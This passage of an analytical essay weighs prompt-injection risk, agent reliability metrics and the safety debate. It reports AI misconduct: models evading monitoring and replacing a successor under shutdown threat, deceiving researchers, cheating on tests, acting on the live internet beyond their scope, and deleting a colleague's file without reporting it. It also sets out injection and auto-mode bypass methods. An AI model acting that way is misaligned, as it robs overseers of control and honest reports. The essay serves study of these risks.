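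Users often create the dangerous combination themselves. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to language models, encourages them to mix tools from different suppliers, so an email reader and a web tool that are each safe alone may be unsafe together. Willison thinks it unreasonable to expect ordinary users to work out which combinations are unsafe.

### Why 99% is a failing grade

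Vendors also sell filters, often AI models themselves, that try to spot malicious text before the main model reads it. Some may stop 99% of attacks, but Willison says that "in application security, 99% is a failing grade".

Suppose a filter stops 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent. The attacker's chance of getting through at least once in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. After 459 attempts, it exceeds 99%. By the same formula, a model with a 1% success rate can be useful for finding proofs. One success is enough in both cases, and it can be confirmed, by Lean for a proof and by the arrival of the stolen data for an attack.

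The same calculation applies to honest work, but it matters much less there. A bookkeeping agent that gets 99% of invoices right also has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake in a hundred invoices. That may be good enough, because the expected damage is one wrong invoice, and someone may catch it. An attacker picks the most damaging error available, keeps trying until it happens, and can then send the same message to everyone whose agent runs on the same model. Willison objected on these grounds when The Economist recommended that AI engineers build in spare strength, as Victorian engineers did with unreliable iron. Nobody was trying to make the iron fail where it would do the most damage.

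Real attempts, however, are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from the security firm Gray Swan for an earlier Claude model. A strong attack worked 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. Independent attempts at 4.7% would have given about 38% within ten and 99% within a hundred. Repetition still helped the attacker a great deal, but less than it would have if attempts were independent, presumably because some tasks are much harder to subvert than others.

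Under Willison's grading, taken literally, every defence that isn't perfect fails, which seems too strict. A filter that misses one attempt in a million might be fine if the operator blocks an attacker after ten tries. The stakes also matter. Card companies tolerate some fraud because they can refund it, but the leak of a medical record can't be undone. Willison's argument is strongest where attempts are easy and anonymous and the damage is permanent, which fairly describes an agent that reads email from strangers.

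### How well the newest models resist

Developers who train models to resist these attacks can point to fast progress. Anthropic's September 2026 results for Claude Fable 5.1 include a test in which Gray Swan ran 1,804 attacks from public hacking competitions in 37 scenarios. An attack succeeded if it caused harm such as stolen data, destroyed files or unintended payments. Single attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 0.1% of the time. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time against the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others.

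Anthropic warns that testing against a fixed list of known attacks can make a model look more secure than it is. So it also reports a harder test, in which Gray Swan trained an attacking program on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models and then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario. The coding figures below are for models with Anthropic's detectors for planted instructions switched on.

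| Test | Model | Attempts that succeeded | Success with repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks | Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% within 15 attempts |
| Known attacks | Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% within 15 attempts |
| Trained attacker, coding | Fable 5.1 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 scenarios |
| Trained attacker, coding | Opus 5 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 scenarios |
| Trained attacker, coding | Sonnet 5 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 scenarios |

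The coding results directly test Willison's 99% argument. Opus 5 and its detectors stopped 99.6% of attempts, but the attacker still succeeded in more than a quarter of the scenarios. Anthropic replies that the test deliberately favours the attacker, because a real attacker usually can't practise on the target and each further attempt raises the risk of detection. Both points are fair, though the second matters less when an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes.

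Newer models don't always resist prompt injection better. Fable 5.1 did worse than the older Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 against the trained attacker, and Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking these attacks. Resistance also depends heavily on the setting. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a constrained coding environment. When the model worked through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards.

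The security writer Bruce Schneier takes a position between Willison and the developers. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), he argues that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A commenter disputed that it is impossible, arguing that the paper Schneier linked was about jailbreaks and that a future model need not read everything as one undifferentiated stream. That seems logically right, but nobody in the exchange named a widely used model that works differently. In July, Schneier quoted an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Opus 5. By September the figure was 4.8%, presumably because Anthropic's report now included nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, rather than because the model had got worse.

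OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* criticises the company for comparing the problem to scams that people fall for, since users can learn to spot a scam but only developers can repair a model. Some months later, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent had failed in all 129 test scenarios.

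Anthropic made its boldest claim in August 2026 for Claude Code's auto mode, in which a separate classifier blocks actions that look dangerous. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, attempted 720 attacks across 72 scenarios, and none succeeded against the three newest models. Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar joked that the company should have titled the announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". In Anthropic's comparison of auto mode with human approval, only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command that appeared partway through their work, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of those commands.

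Willison accepted the comparison with people, who soon get tired of clicking "OK". On prompt injection, he wrote that he would "love to believe" Anthropic but wanted more independent confirmation. His view had already shifted somewhat in June, when about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts to extract a secret from Fernando Irarrázaval's email assistant and every attempt failed. The result surprised Willison, who said that the laboratories' training did seem to make attacks much harder. He still would not deploy a system in which one successful attack could do irreversible damage.

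Some of that caution is statistically justified. If 720 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The attempts also cover only attacks that somebody thought to include. On 27 August Willison reported that Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode, which Rehberger said worked 80% of the time. It got Claude Code to download an archive and then run harmless-looking code that loaded a malicious file from it. In a few runs the agent noticed the malware and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the agent's attempt. Willison agreed with a reader who pointed out that this wasn't really prompt injection, because the agent had never followed a planted instruction. The attack therefore doesn't contradict the 720 failures as a result about prompt injection, but it makes them less reassuring about security.

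### The missing disaster

Willison has predicted the consequences too early. In a podcast he announced in August 2025, he predicted a major breach within six months, but in May 2026 he wrote of a disaster "that we still haven't seen". He had also predicted a disaster involving coding agents during 2026, and said in August that he would dearly like to be wrong.

Rehberger explains the quiet using the sociologist Diane Vaughan's work on the Challenger space shuttle. Organisations that skip a precaution and get away with it come to treat skipping it as normal. AI companies, he argues, "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". He may well be right, but his argument means that a year without successful attacks could never count as evidence against him. Losses relative to the number of agents in use would be better evidence, but none of these writers provides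 that figure.

There have been real break-ins. In early 2026, the makers of Cline, a coding tool, used an agent to sort issues filed by strangers. The researcher Adnan Khan showed that an issue's title could hijack the agent and, through a storage area it shared with another process, expose the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. Cline's makers were slow to act on his report, and an anonymous attacker published an altered version that installed another AI agent but did nothing worse.

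An agent can also do this sort of damage with no attacker involved. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute set agents hacking exercises with open internet access and the developers' cyber filters off, and in 19 instances they took unsanctioned action on the live internet. In the worst, Claude Mythos 5 offered malicious code to a real software project and created a second account to vouch for it. The attacks failed. Willison found the behaviour "entirely unsurprising" because the institute had not isolated the agents from the network. The institute could not say how far the model understood that it was targeting real people, but isolation would have kept it away from the project regardless.

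## The view that reliability can be measured and improved

Isolating an agent limits the damage from its mistakes but doesn't make them rarer. In *RFC AI Agent Security*, Princeton University's reply to a request for information, Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and their colleagues wrote that even when nobody is attacking them, agents behave inconsistently from run to run and can't tell when they are likely to fail. They regard this as an engineering problem and recommend measuring errors task by task, building systems that make fewer of them, and holding systems to a higher standard when they work without supervision. Timothy B. Lee, whom Riley put in the same "Princeton School", takes a similar approach in Understanding AI, where he checked Zitron's revenue spreadsheet date by date.

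### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their wider position in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. The word "normal" is slightly misleading, since they also apply it to electricity and the internet. They mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep control of, and that its effects will take decades to arrive. Laboratories can improve a model quickly, but companies then have to turn it into products, and hospitals or law firms have to reorganise their work around them.

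The "capability-reliability gap", as they call it, slows the process of turning models into products. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess within hours by playing against itself, because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of driving, collecting data and driving better, but this took more than two decades because developers could expand each round of driving only as far as safety allowed.

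Their rules for using AI come mostly from older fields. An agent should have access only to what its job requires, its actions should be reversible where possible, and a circuit breaker should stop it when it crosses a set threshold. They think the market will often enforce such rules, and point out that Waymo, the most cautious of four self-driving companies, is also the most successful. They admit that this didn't happen with social media, where harms are much harder to trace to a product.

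In September 2025 they renamed their newsletter from AI Snake Oil to AI as Normal Technology. They told readers not to mistake them for AI sceptics. They also said that a disappointing new model was no reason to agree with them, because they expect slow effects even if capabilities improve fast. The mathematics of 2026 is therefore not a problem for them as it is for Marcus, but this expectation also makes their thesis hard to test. They concede that many readers find it "almost tautological". Their claim about reliability is easier to test, because anyone can run an agent many times and count the failures.

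### What an average hides

Epic, a maker of hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate when Epic tested it, but it missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly reflected cases that doctors had already recognized.

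A test run honestly can mislead too if it reports only an average. Suppose an agent gets each step of a job right 95% of the time, its errors are independent, and nobody corrects them. It will finish a 20-step job correctly about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step, the figure is 82%. The four-point difference per step more than doubles the number of jobs finished correctly, though it would look minor in a table of benchmark scores.

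Agents that can correct their mistakes succeed much more often. If an agent detects a share d of its mistakes and gets one more try at each of those steps, its success rate per step rises from p to p + (1 − p)dp. An agent that starts at 95% and detects 80% of its mistakes reaches 98.8% per step, and it finishes 79% of its 20-step jobs instead of 36%. Coding suits agents partly because they can detect a mistake when a program crashes. But the formula assumes that a failed step does no lasting damage, so it doesn't apply when an agent deletes a database, for example.

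Independence is also a strong assumption. If all the bad steps fell in one job out of ten, half the steps in that job would be wrong. The success rate per step would still be 95%, but the agent would finish 90% of its jobs.

The same problem comes up when an agent repeats a single task. An agent that succeeds in 90% of runs has only a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. Researchers call the chance of succeeding in all k runs pass^k, and the chance of succeeding in at least one of them pass@k. For this agent, pass@8 is 99.999999%. Pass@k is the relevant measure for a mathematician with a proof checker, who needs only one success, while pass^k is the relevant one for a company that issues refunds, which needs every run to succeed.

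### The Princeton measurements

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two existing benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. In τ-bench, the agent plays an airline's customer-service clerk who can change bookings and issue refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton group used only the other 26.

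They divided reliability into four dimensions, borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Dimension | How they tested it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times | Low for every model, and often no better in larger ones |
| Robustness | Reworded instructions, broke tools, changed data formats | Most models coped with faults and formats, but rewording still hurt many |
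| Predictability | Asked the agent how confident it was after each task | Confidence matched average success better in newer models, but often failed to pick out the failures |
| Safety | Had a language model look for broken rules | Newer models broke fewer, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation |

Predictability involves more than calibration. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help users decide which answers to check. The separate skill of identifying likely failures has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than earlier ones.

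Reliability rose more slowly than accuracy. Over 24 months the overall score, which averages the first three dimensions, improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The researchers left safety out of the average because averaging would hide rare disasters. An agent that causes the worst kind of harm in 1% of tasks, and no harm in the rest, would score 0.99 for safety.

In *New Paper*, their February 2026 summary for newsletter readers, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave consistency scores of 30% to 75%. An agent with the same success rate on every task would score 30% if that rate were about 77%, and 75% if it were about 93%. That range comes from the preprint, and in the published version they thank four readers for spotting a mistake in the consistency calculation, so the range may have changed.

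Part of the gap between reliability and accuracy comes from the definitions. Better accuracy can even lower an agent's consistency score. If an agent goes from always failing a task to succeeding four times in five, its score falls from 1 to 0.36, though nearly any user would prefer the new version. "Reliability has barely improved" is therefore true of the group's measure, but it doesn't mean that users get about as many wrong answers as they did two years ago.

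The tests were also fairly narrow. For each benchmark, the group used one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and it has not yet tested Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review that adds recoverability and governability to the four dimensions, warns that agents' rankings can change depending on the tasks and the judge. That is a real worry here because one of the two benchmarks had only 26 tasks.

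In the newsletter, Rabanser and colleagues say they don't expect reliability to keep improving in a straight line, which would make agents perfectly reliable in three years. They think going from 90% to 99% is about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. They also estimate that, for high-stakes work without supervision, accuracy would have to reach somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999% before the pattern of errors stopped mattering. At 99.9%, an agent that does a thousand independent jobs still has a 63% chance of at least one failure, compared with 1% at 99.999%.

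Reliability requirements are much less demanding when a person reviews the output. Coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes because a programmer can reject a bad suggestion. This fits the earlier arithmetic on checking. Zitron's demand that a tool do things "right every time" makes sense for an agent that nobody supervises, but it is far too strict for an assistant.

### A month with Devin

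Benchmarks leave out much of what makes software work difficult, so trials by people doing real work are useful evidence. One of the most careful early trials is *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, which the research company Answer.AI published in January 2025. Devin was a coding agent from the start-up Cognition, which promoted it as a fully autonomous software engineer. A user described a task in the chat program Slack, and Devin worked on it alone, with its own browser and code editor.

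Devin's first tasks went well. It copied data from the note-taking service Notion into a Google spreadsheet and guided its user through the account settings. This took about an hour, but only a few minutes of the user's time. Using only his phone, one member of the team had it build a tracker for the positions of Jupiter and Saturn. The team then gave it more work, and by the end of the month it had tried 20 tasks.

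| Kind of task | Success | Failure | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating a new project | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Research | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Analysing existing code | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Changing existing code | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 14 | 3 |

Devin often took a long time to fail. It spent more than a day trying to put several applications into a single deployment on the hosting service Railway, which doesn't allow that, and it invented features in the process. When the team asked it to collect 25 papers from Google Scholar, it got stuck reading the page's code. One person spent several hours trying to get Devin to build a feature, gave up, and wrote it themselves in about 90 minutes.

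The team was most concerned that it could not predict which tasks would succeed. None of the nine tasks on existing code in the table did, which may reflect a pattern, but if the three successes had been distributed at random among the 20 tasks, there would still have been about a 14% chance that none fell among those nine. Several of the failures also involved nbdev, a programming tool that Devin never learned to use, so a company that didn't use nbdev might have had better results.

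Cognition had advertised that Devin could resolve 13.86% of the real software problems in a benchmark called SWE-bench, about three times as many as earlier systems. Answer.AI found a similar success rate of 15%, though the match may be a coincidence because the tasks were different and the sample was small. Customers could not use the advertised average to predict which tasks Devin would complete.

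One of Devin's failures is hard to classify. It produced a colour theme for a website that looked finished, but when the user tried to change the theme, they found that it had no effect, because the colours on the screen came from the default theme. Devin may not have realised the theme was broken, or its training may have taught it to make work look finished. The team didn't need to know which explanation was right to record a failure.

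The test is now out of date. By April 2025, an engineer at Liquid AI who had also found Devin disappointing wrote in *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025) that it had become productive once he split up large jobs and expected it to do 30% to 50% of the work. A year later, agents were taking on larger projects. In May 2026, Google announced that a team of its agents had built an operating system for $916.92.

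Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with three colleagues, doubted parts of Google's account. The "single prompt" was many thousands of lines long, and Google hadn't checked whether the agents had copied one of the many student operating systems available online. In an earlier run the agents had appeared to cheat, so Google added safeguards and started again. Because Google released neither the code nor the logs, outsiders couldn't tell how many attempts the result took, and one success is evidence of capability rather than reliability. But they also saw "mounting evidence" that agents can work on some kinds of task for very long periods without getting stuck or confused, which Devin could not do.

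Agents' performance remained uneven. In Fortune's *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging* (2026), a reporter describes an agent that had trouble sorting data in a spreadsheet but later built a sophisticated budget forecast. Claude Code made the same reporter a business strategy game that looked great, but its rules made no sense.

### Objections from both sides

A sceptic like Zitron can object that measurement makes products look credible when nobody should be selling them. Cognition's product, for example, scored 13.86%, which means it failed about six times in seven, yet it became exciting once the company compared it with products that failed even more often. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could game their measures or use them to justify releasing a system too early. They recommend minimum scores before an agent moves from a trial to real work, as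 aviation requires certification before an aircraft enters service. But the companies that sell and buy agents would mostly do this testing themselves, whereas a regulator certifies aircraft.

The objection is a good argument against letting vendors choose the test but a weak one against measurement, which sceptics need as much as anyone. Answer.AI's count did more to undermine the claims about Devin than a general statement that language models don't work could have.

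Safety researchers object that calling AI "normal" assumes that no system will act on aims of its own. Narayanan and Kapoor do discuss such systems, but they call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They mainly argue that organisations give a system power gradually, so a robot that steals paperclips when told to fetch them as quickly as possible will be taken out of use long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory.

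That argument works for a system that misbehaves whenever it can, but it is much weaker for one that behaves well in a trial because it is being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this possibility, known as deceptive alignment. They regard deception as "a mere engineering problem" and think developers can detect it partly by examining a model's internals and partly with the help of other AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, takes the early signs more seriously. In an interview quoted in Prospect, he said of models that lie to users: "we're pretty sure they knew that the thing they were saying was false".

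The reliability scores can't settle this dispute. Rabanser and colleagues state that an agent could be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user doesn't share. Their measure of rule-breaking records that an agent skipped an identity check, for example, but not why, so an agent that forgot the rule gets the same score as one that ignored it to finish sooner.

The most detailed reply from the safety side is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which Scott Alexander co-wrote. It accepts that monitoring and restricted access will work while AI is roughly as capable as people, but expects AI to become far more capable within about a decade. It argues that ordinary computer security assumes you know who is on your side, and nobody worries that a spam filter is plotting against them. An intelligence agency can't assume this, so besides locking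 its doors, it has to check whether its own staff are working for the enemy.

The AI Futures Project also doubts that rules on use are followed even now. Narayanan and Kapoor took much of their evidence for slow adoption from careful institutions such as hospitals, but the AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without involving their institutions. This seems to be the stronger of the two points because it doesn't depend on a forecast. A hospital can't set a minimum score for a chatbot if it doesn't know its doctors are using one.

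Narayanan and Kapoor answered in AI as Normal Technology that Alexander's response mostly talked past them. They wrote that controlling AI without first aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard", and that a system can't remove external limits by improving its own design. They also said that a reader could accept their economic argument and reject the one about safety. The journalist Derek Thompson did more or less that in May 2026, when he wrote that the normal-technology view seemed to fit much of the evidence so far but that the dangers of AI might justify extraordinary government action.

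## Why safety researchers worry more about capable systems

The dangers Thompson had in mind don't depend on AI being bad at its work. Safety researchers expect mistakes caused by limited ability, such as inventing a court case, to become rarer as models improve, but they don't expect this of wrong aims. A system that is misaligned in Christiano's sense, meaning it isn't trying to do what its operator wants, does more harm the more capable it is, so a highly reliable system can be more dangerous than an erratic one.

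### How reliability can add to the danger

Raising an agent's success rate per step from 95% to 99% more than doubles its chance of finishing a 20-step job, even if its owner would strongly object to the goal. An unreliable agent with a harmful goal would probably fail early and give its owner some warning.

Reliability also affects how closely people check a system's work. Suppose checking an output costs $10 and an uncaught mistake costs $500. Checking everything pays for itself if more than 2% of the outputs are wrong. Once the error rate falls to 1%, a sensible owner stops, because each $10 check prevents only $5 of damage on average. That is the right decision if the remaining mistakes are accidents, but it could be a terrible one if the system has an aim of its own, because deliberate harm could cost more than $500 and nobody would be checking for it. Owners also tend to give more access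 and more important work to systems they trust.

This argument is about what happens if capable systems have wrong aims. It doesn't show that they do, and someone who thinks this is very rare can accept every step without worrying. It also doesn't account for how much people use a system. If the error rate halves but usage triples, people get 50% more wrong answers.

### What tests found in 2026

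In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its work on models after finding that its upcoming model, Astra, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Axios took this to mean that Astra was showing signs of misalignment, but Altman's statement doesn't establish that, because a model can be too good at hacking for the safeguards around it and still do exactly what its users ask.

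The next case was more clearly about alignment. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the new model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that in internal tests the model disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks. It was also supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. Safety researchers worry about this combination because an agent that needs less help also gets less supervision. Outsiders have to trust OpenAI's judgment, because the company set the safety bar and ran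 the tests.

Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November and did very well in an outside test by the security company Gray Swan. The test measures "reward hacking", in which an agent finds a shortcut to a good score instead of doing the job. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives further results.

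| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic, which make the strongest public models, took the seven best places among the 20 models tested. That is evidence against a crude version of the safety argument, that capability itself brings bad aims. It doesn't contradict the more careful version, that capability increases the damage a given bad aim can cause. With 25 scenarios and a few repeats of each, a rate of 0.8% probably comes from very few runs, so small differences near the top mean little. The gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be chance.

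In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. Cawley's (2026) headline, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, suggests that such behaviour is a warning about more serious work. There is some evidence for this. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August, in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour, and an incident in July, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a test. But an agent could also delete a colleague's file through carelessness, and the rate of such deletions alone can't distinguish carelessness from cheating.

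The UK's AI Security Institute tested models on hacking exercises in which they had to find a hidden "flag" within set limits. It counted any attempt to go outside the limits as cheating, and every model it tested cheated in some runs. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its 475 runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, with 475 runs for each model, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Differences of that size could easily be due to chance. If models cheated because they were incompetent, one would expect cheating to decline over three successive models, and it apparently didn't.

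CyberScoop reports that a model's tendency to cheat was unrelated to its capability. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* quotes the institute making a slightly weaker claim, that training methods substantially shape cheating and that it is "not just raw capability". Either way, developers can presumably reduce cheating through training, as OpenAI seems to have done by November, although the two tests are too different to compare directly. CyberScoop adds that the problem could get worse even if the rate of cheating stays constant, because later models may be better at it.

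When asked about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, and sometimes said that the rules allowed it. AISI thinks some of these answers may reflect genuine misunderstanding, which would make the cheating in those cases a reliability problem.

A drop in recorded cheating could also mislead. If developers penalise a model whenever the reasoning it writes before answering mentions a shortcut, the model may learn to take fewer shortcuts or only to mention fewer. Someone who judges the model by that reasoning can't tell which. With an ordinary fault, fewer recorded failures usually mean fewer actual failures, but that doesn't follow when training has also changed what the model discloses.

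### "Fake and sucks" against "real and dangerous"

In December 2024, Casey Newton presented much of the safety researchers' case to a general audience and accused newsletter writers of distracting people from it. Newton writes about technology in his newsletter, Platformer, and co-hosts the New York Times podcast Hard Fork. He had just attended the Curve, a new conference in Berkeley for engineers, safety researchers, academics and people who had worked in government, and heard no one there say that AI development should speed up.

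*The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, Casey Newton's essay in Platformer, describes an "enormous disconnect" between external and internal critics of AI. External critics post on social networks and in newsletters, and Newton associates them with the view that AI "is fake and sucks". Internal critics build or study AI, and tend to think it is "real and dangerous". Newton agrees with the internal critics.

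According to Newton, the external critics argue that language models only predict text and so can't become superintelligent. They also argue that making the models bigger is bringing smaller gains, that the limits are permanent, and that the products will therefore never be good enough to repay what the companies spent. Newton associated this view with Marcus, and complained that people who hold it stare at "the floor of AI's current abilities" while developers raise the ceiling. Marcus told him by email that past growth did not guarantee future growth: "Babies double in size every month or two until they don't".

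Newton argued that AI was real, citing ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users, the $250 billion that technology companies planned to spend on infrastructure the following year, and examples such as a bank that said it had halved its customers' losses from scams. The spending is the weakest evidence because it reflects what companies believe, and they have been wrong before.

To show that AI was dangerous, Newton quoted Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, who said that Amazon had gone from seeing about 100 million attempted attacks a day to 750 million within six or seven months. That count doesn't show how many of the attacks involved AI. Newton's other figures came from OpenAI's tests of its model o1, and were the only ones in his essay that bore on what a system was trying to do. When testers indicated to o1 that it would be shut down, it tried to disable the monitoring in 5% of cases. In another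 test, it tried to replace its planned successor with itself in 2% of cases. Newton thought this was probably no reason to panic, because OpenAI had left the model free to be devious.

Marcus replied the next day, and his best objection was that Newton had treated "sucks" and "dangerous" as alternatives. A system with no grasp of facts is useful for making propaganda, and a system that hallucinates could do terrible damage if an army used it to choose targets. This objection succeeds. The invented cases in the Ohio brief did harm because the system was weak and somebody relied on it anyway.

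Marcus was also right that Newton had misrepresented him. Newton conceded in the essay that Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly", but said his arguments were useful to people who did. They may have been, but that doesn't mean he shared their view. Marcus named 15 other critics whom Newton had ignored, and Riley drew up his longer classification in response to the same essay.

The most useful reply was *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate* by David Karpf, a professor at George Washington University. He argues that a technology can go wrong by working as intended and having unexpected effects at scale, or by spreading into important institutions while it is still flawed. His example is ShotSpotter, which sells police acoustic sensors for locating gunfire. In 2012 the New York Times raised concerns about privacy and surveillance, which matter most if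 the system works. In 2024 the paper reported on an audit that found the system was wasting New York officers' time. Karpf partly blames credulous journalists for governments' decisions to buy a product whose error rates were always too high.

Karpf's ShotSpotter example is a good answer to Newton's remark that there are "no guarantees in tech" and that people adjust to flawed products. People can adjust to a chatbot whose answers they read, but someone the police stop because of a false alarm can't adjust to ShotSpotter. The example shows that people should find out whether a system works before deciding which danger to worry about, though it doesn't show that the dangers of working systems are imaginary.

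Karpf would also judge wrong predictions more harshly the more money and power there is behind them. He grants that sceptics repeatedly said what AI couldn't do and then had to retreat, from text to images to video, but he notes that the industry's promises failed too. His rule is a sensible way to decide whom to investigate, though it doesn't help determine which forecast is true.

In *The phony comforts of the AI industry's useful idiots*, Edward Ongweso Jr. (2024) argued that Newton's scheme ignored company finances, existing harms and technical detail "in favor of press releases and product launches", and that it lumped other kinds of AI together with chatbots in order to defend the chatbots. The complaint about lumping is fair, because a tool's ability to detect tuberculosis from a patient's voice is little evidence of whether a language model can be trusted. The complaint about finances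 has less force against Newton's main claim, because a company can lose money on every customer and still build something dangerous.

In Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences*, Paris Marx, who calls artificial general intelligence a "sci-fi dream", argued that "real and dangerous" was largely the AI safety position, and that belief in superintelligence pushes regulation in directions that suit the industry. Altman did promote the idea while governments were discussing rules after ChatGPT's release. But a belief that suits a company can still be true, and shelving GPT-6.1 Astra presumably went against OpenAI's interests.

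Newton answered his critics in *What I learned from the “AI is fake and sucks” debate*, a Platformer post for paying subscribers. According to Karpf, Newton still thought his framing was fair and that the sceptics were kidding themselves. According to Disconnect, he defended himself by citing his reporting on harms such as deepfakes. He also accused sceptics of intellectual dishonesty about how much the models had improved, and of having little interest in whether scaling would lead to superintelligence.

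The second accusation is plainly wrong about Marcus. In *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, he replied that scaling had been perhaps the driving question of his newsletter since its first post. He said he had never denied the rapid progress up to 2022, only that it was continuing at that pace. He also admitted that models had beaten Winograd schemas, a test of common sense in reading, sooner than he had expected.

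Newton was right about the ceiling, however. In December 2024, Karpf sided with Marcus on scaling because OpenAI's next big model was late and the company was promoting o1 instead. But o1 was a new kind of model that works through problems at length before answering, and a model of that kind settled Erdős's question about distances in 2026. A reader who had concluded from the delay that AI progress was slowing would have been badly wrong. Marcus and Karpf did not draw that conclusion, but neither they nor Marx discussed the o1 test results. The argument was therefore mostly about how well AI worked and hardly touched on what goals it might be pursuing.

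Max Read, who writes the newsletter Read Max, suggested early in 2025 that Newton had been answering a dismissive mood on social media more than the serious critics. That seems the most charitable reading of Newton's essay, and it would explain why the critics it named didn't recognise themselves in it. Read, himself a sceptic, also acknowledged that AI output had become much more reliable since 2022.

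### Newsletters that carry the safety case

Newton's division also didn't clearly cover Mowshowitz, who works outside the laboratories, publishes a newsletter and thinks AI could be catastrophic. Much of his writing is about system cards, the long documents in which laboratories describe how they tested a new model. He quotes the important passages, explains them and says where he disagrees. He also passes on the views of people who fear advanced AI. For example, his post on the Riemann hypothesis quoted Yudkowsky.

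This kind of close reading matters because a score can't show why a model gave an answer. Suppose a model in training gives the answer it thinks its developers expect, rather than the one it believes, so that training won't change its aims. If the expected answer is right, someone scoring the model only for reliability will mark it correct. The public would learn of the problem only if the laboratory noticed it and wrote about it, and most people will never open a system card. Mowshowitz's posts are so long, though, that his readers must be fairly committed.

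Dwarkesh Patel reaches people mainly through a podcast of long interviews, many of them with AI researchers. A prediction to this audience that AI will soon match the best human researchers is a forecast about capability. It also raises a safety concern for listeners who accept the argument that AI could have the wrong aims, because such rapid progress would leave less time to find and correct those aims.

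### What each side thinks the other neglects

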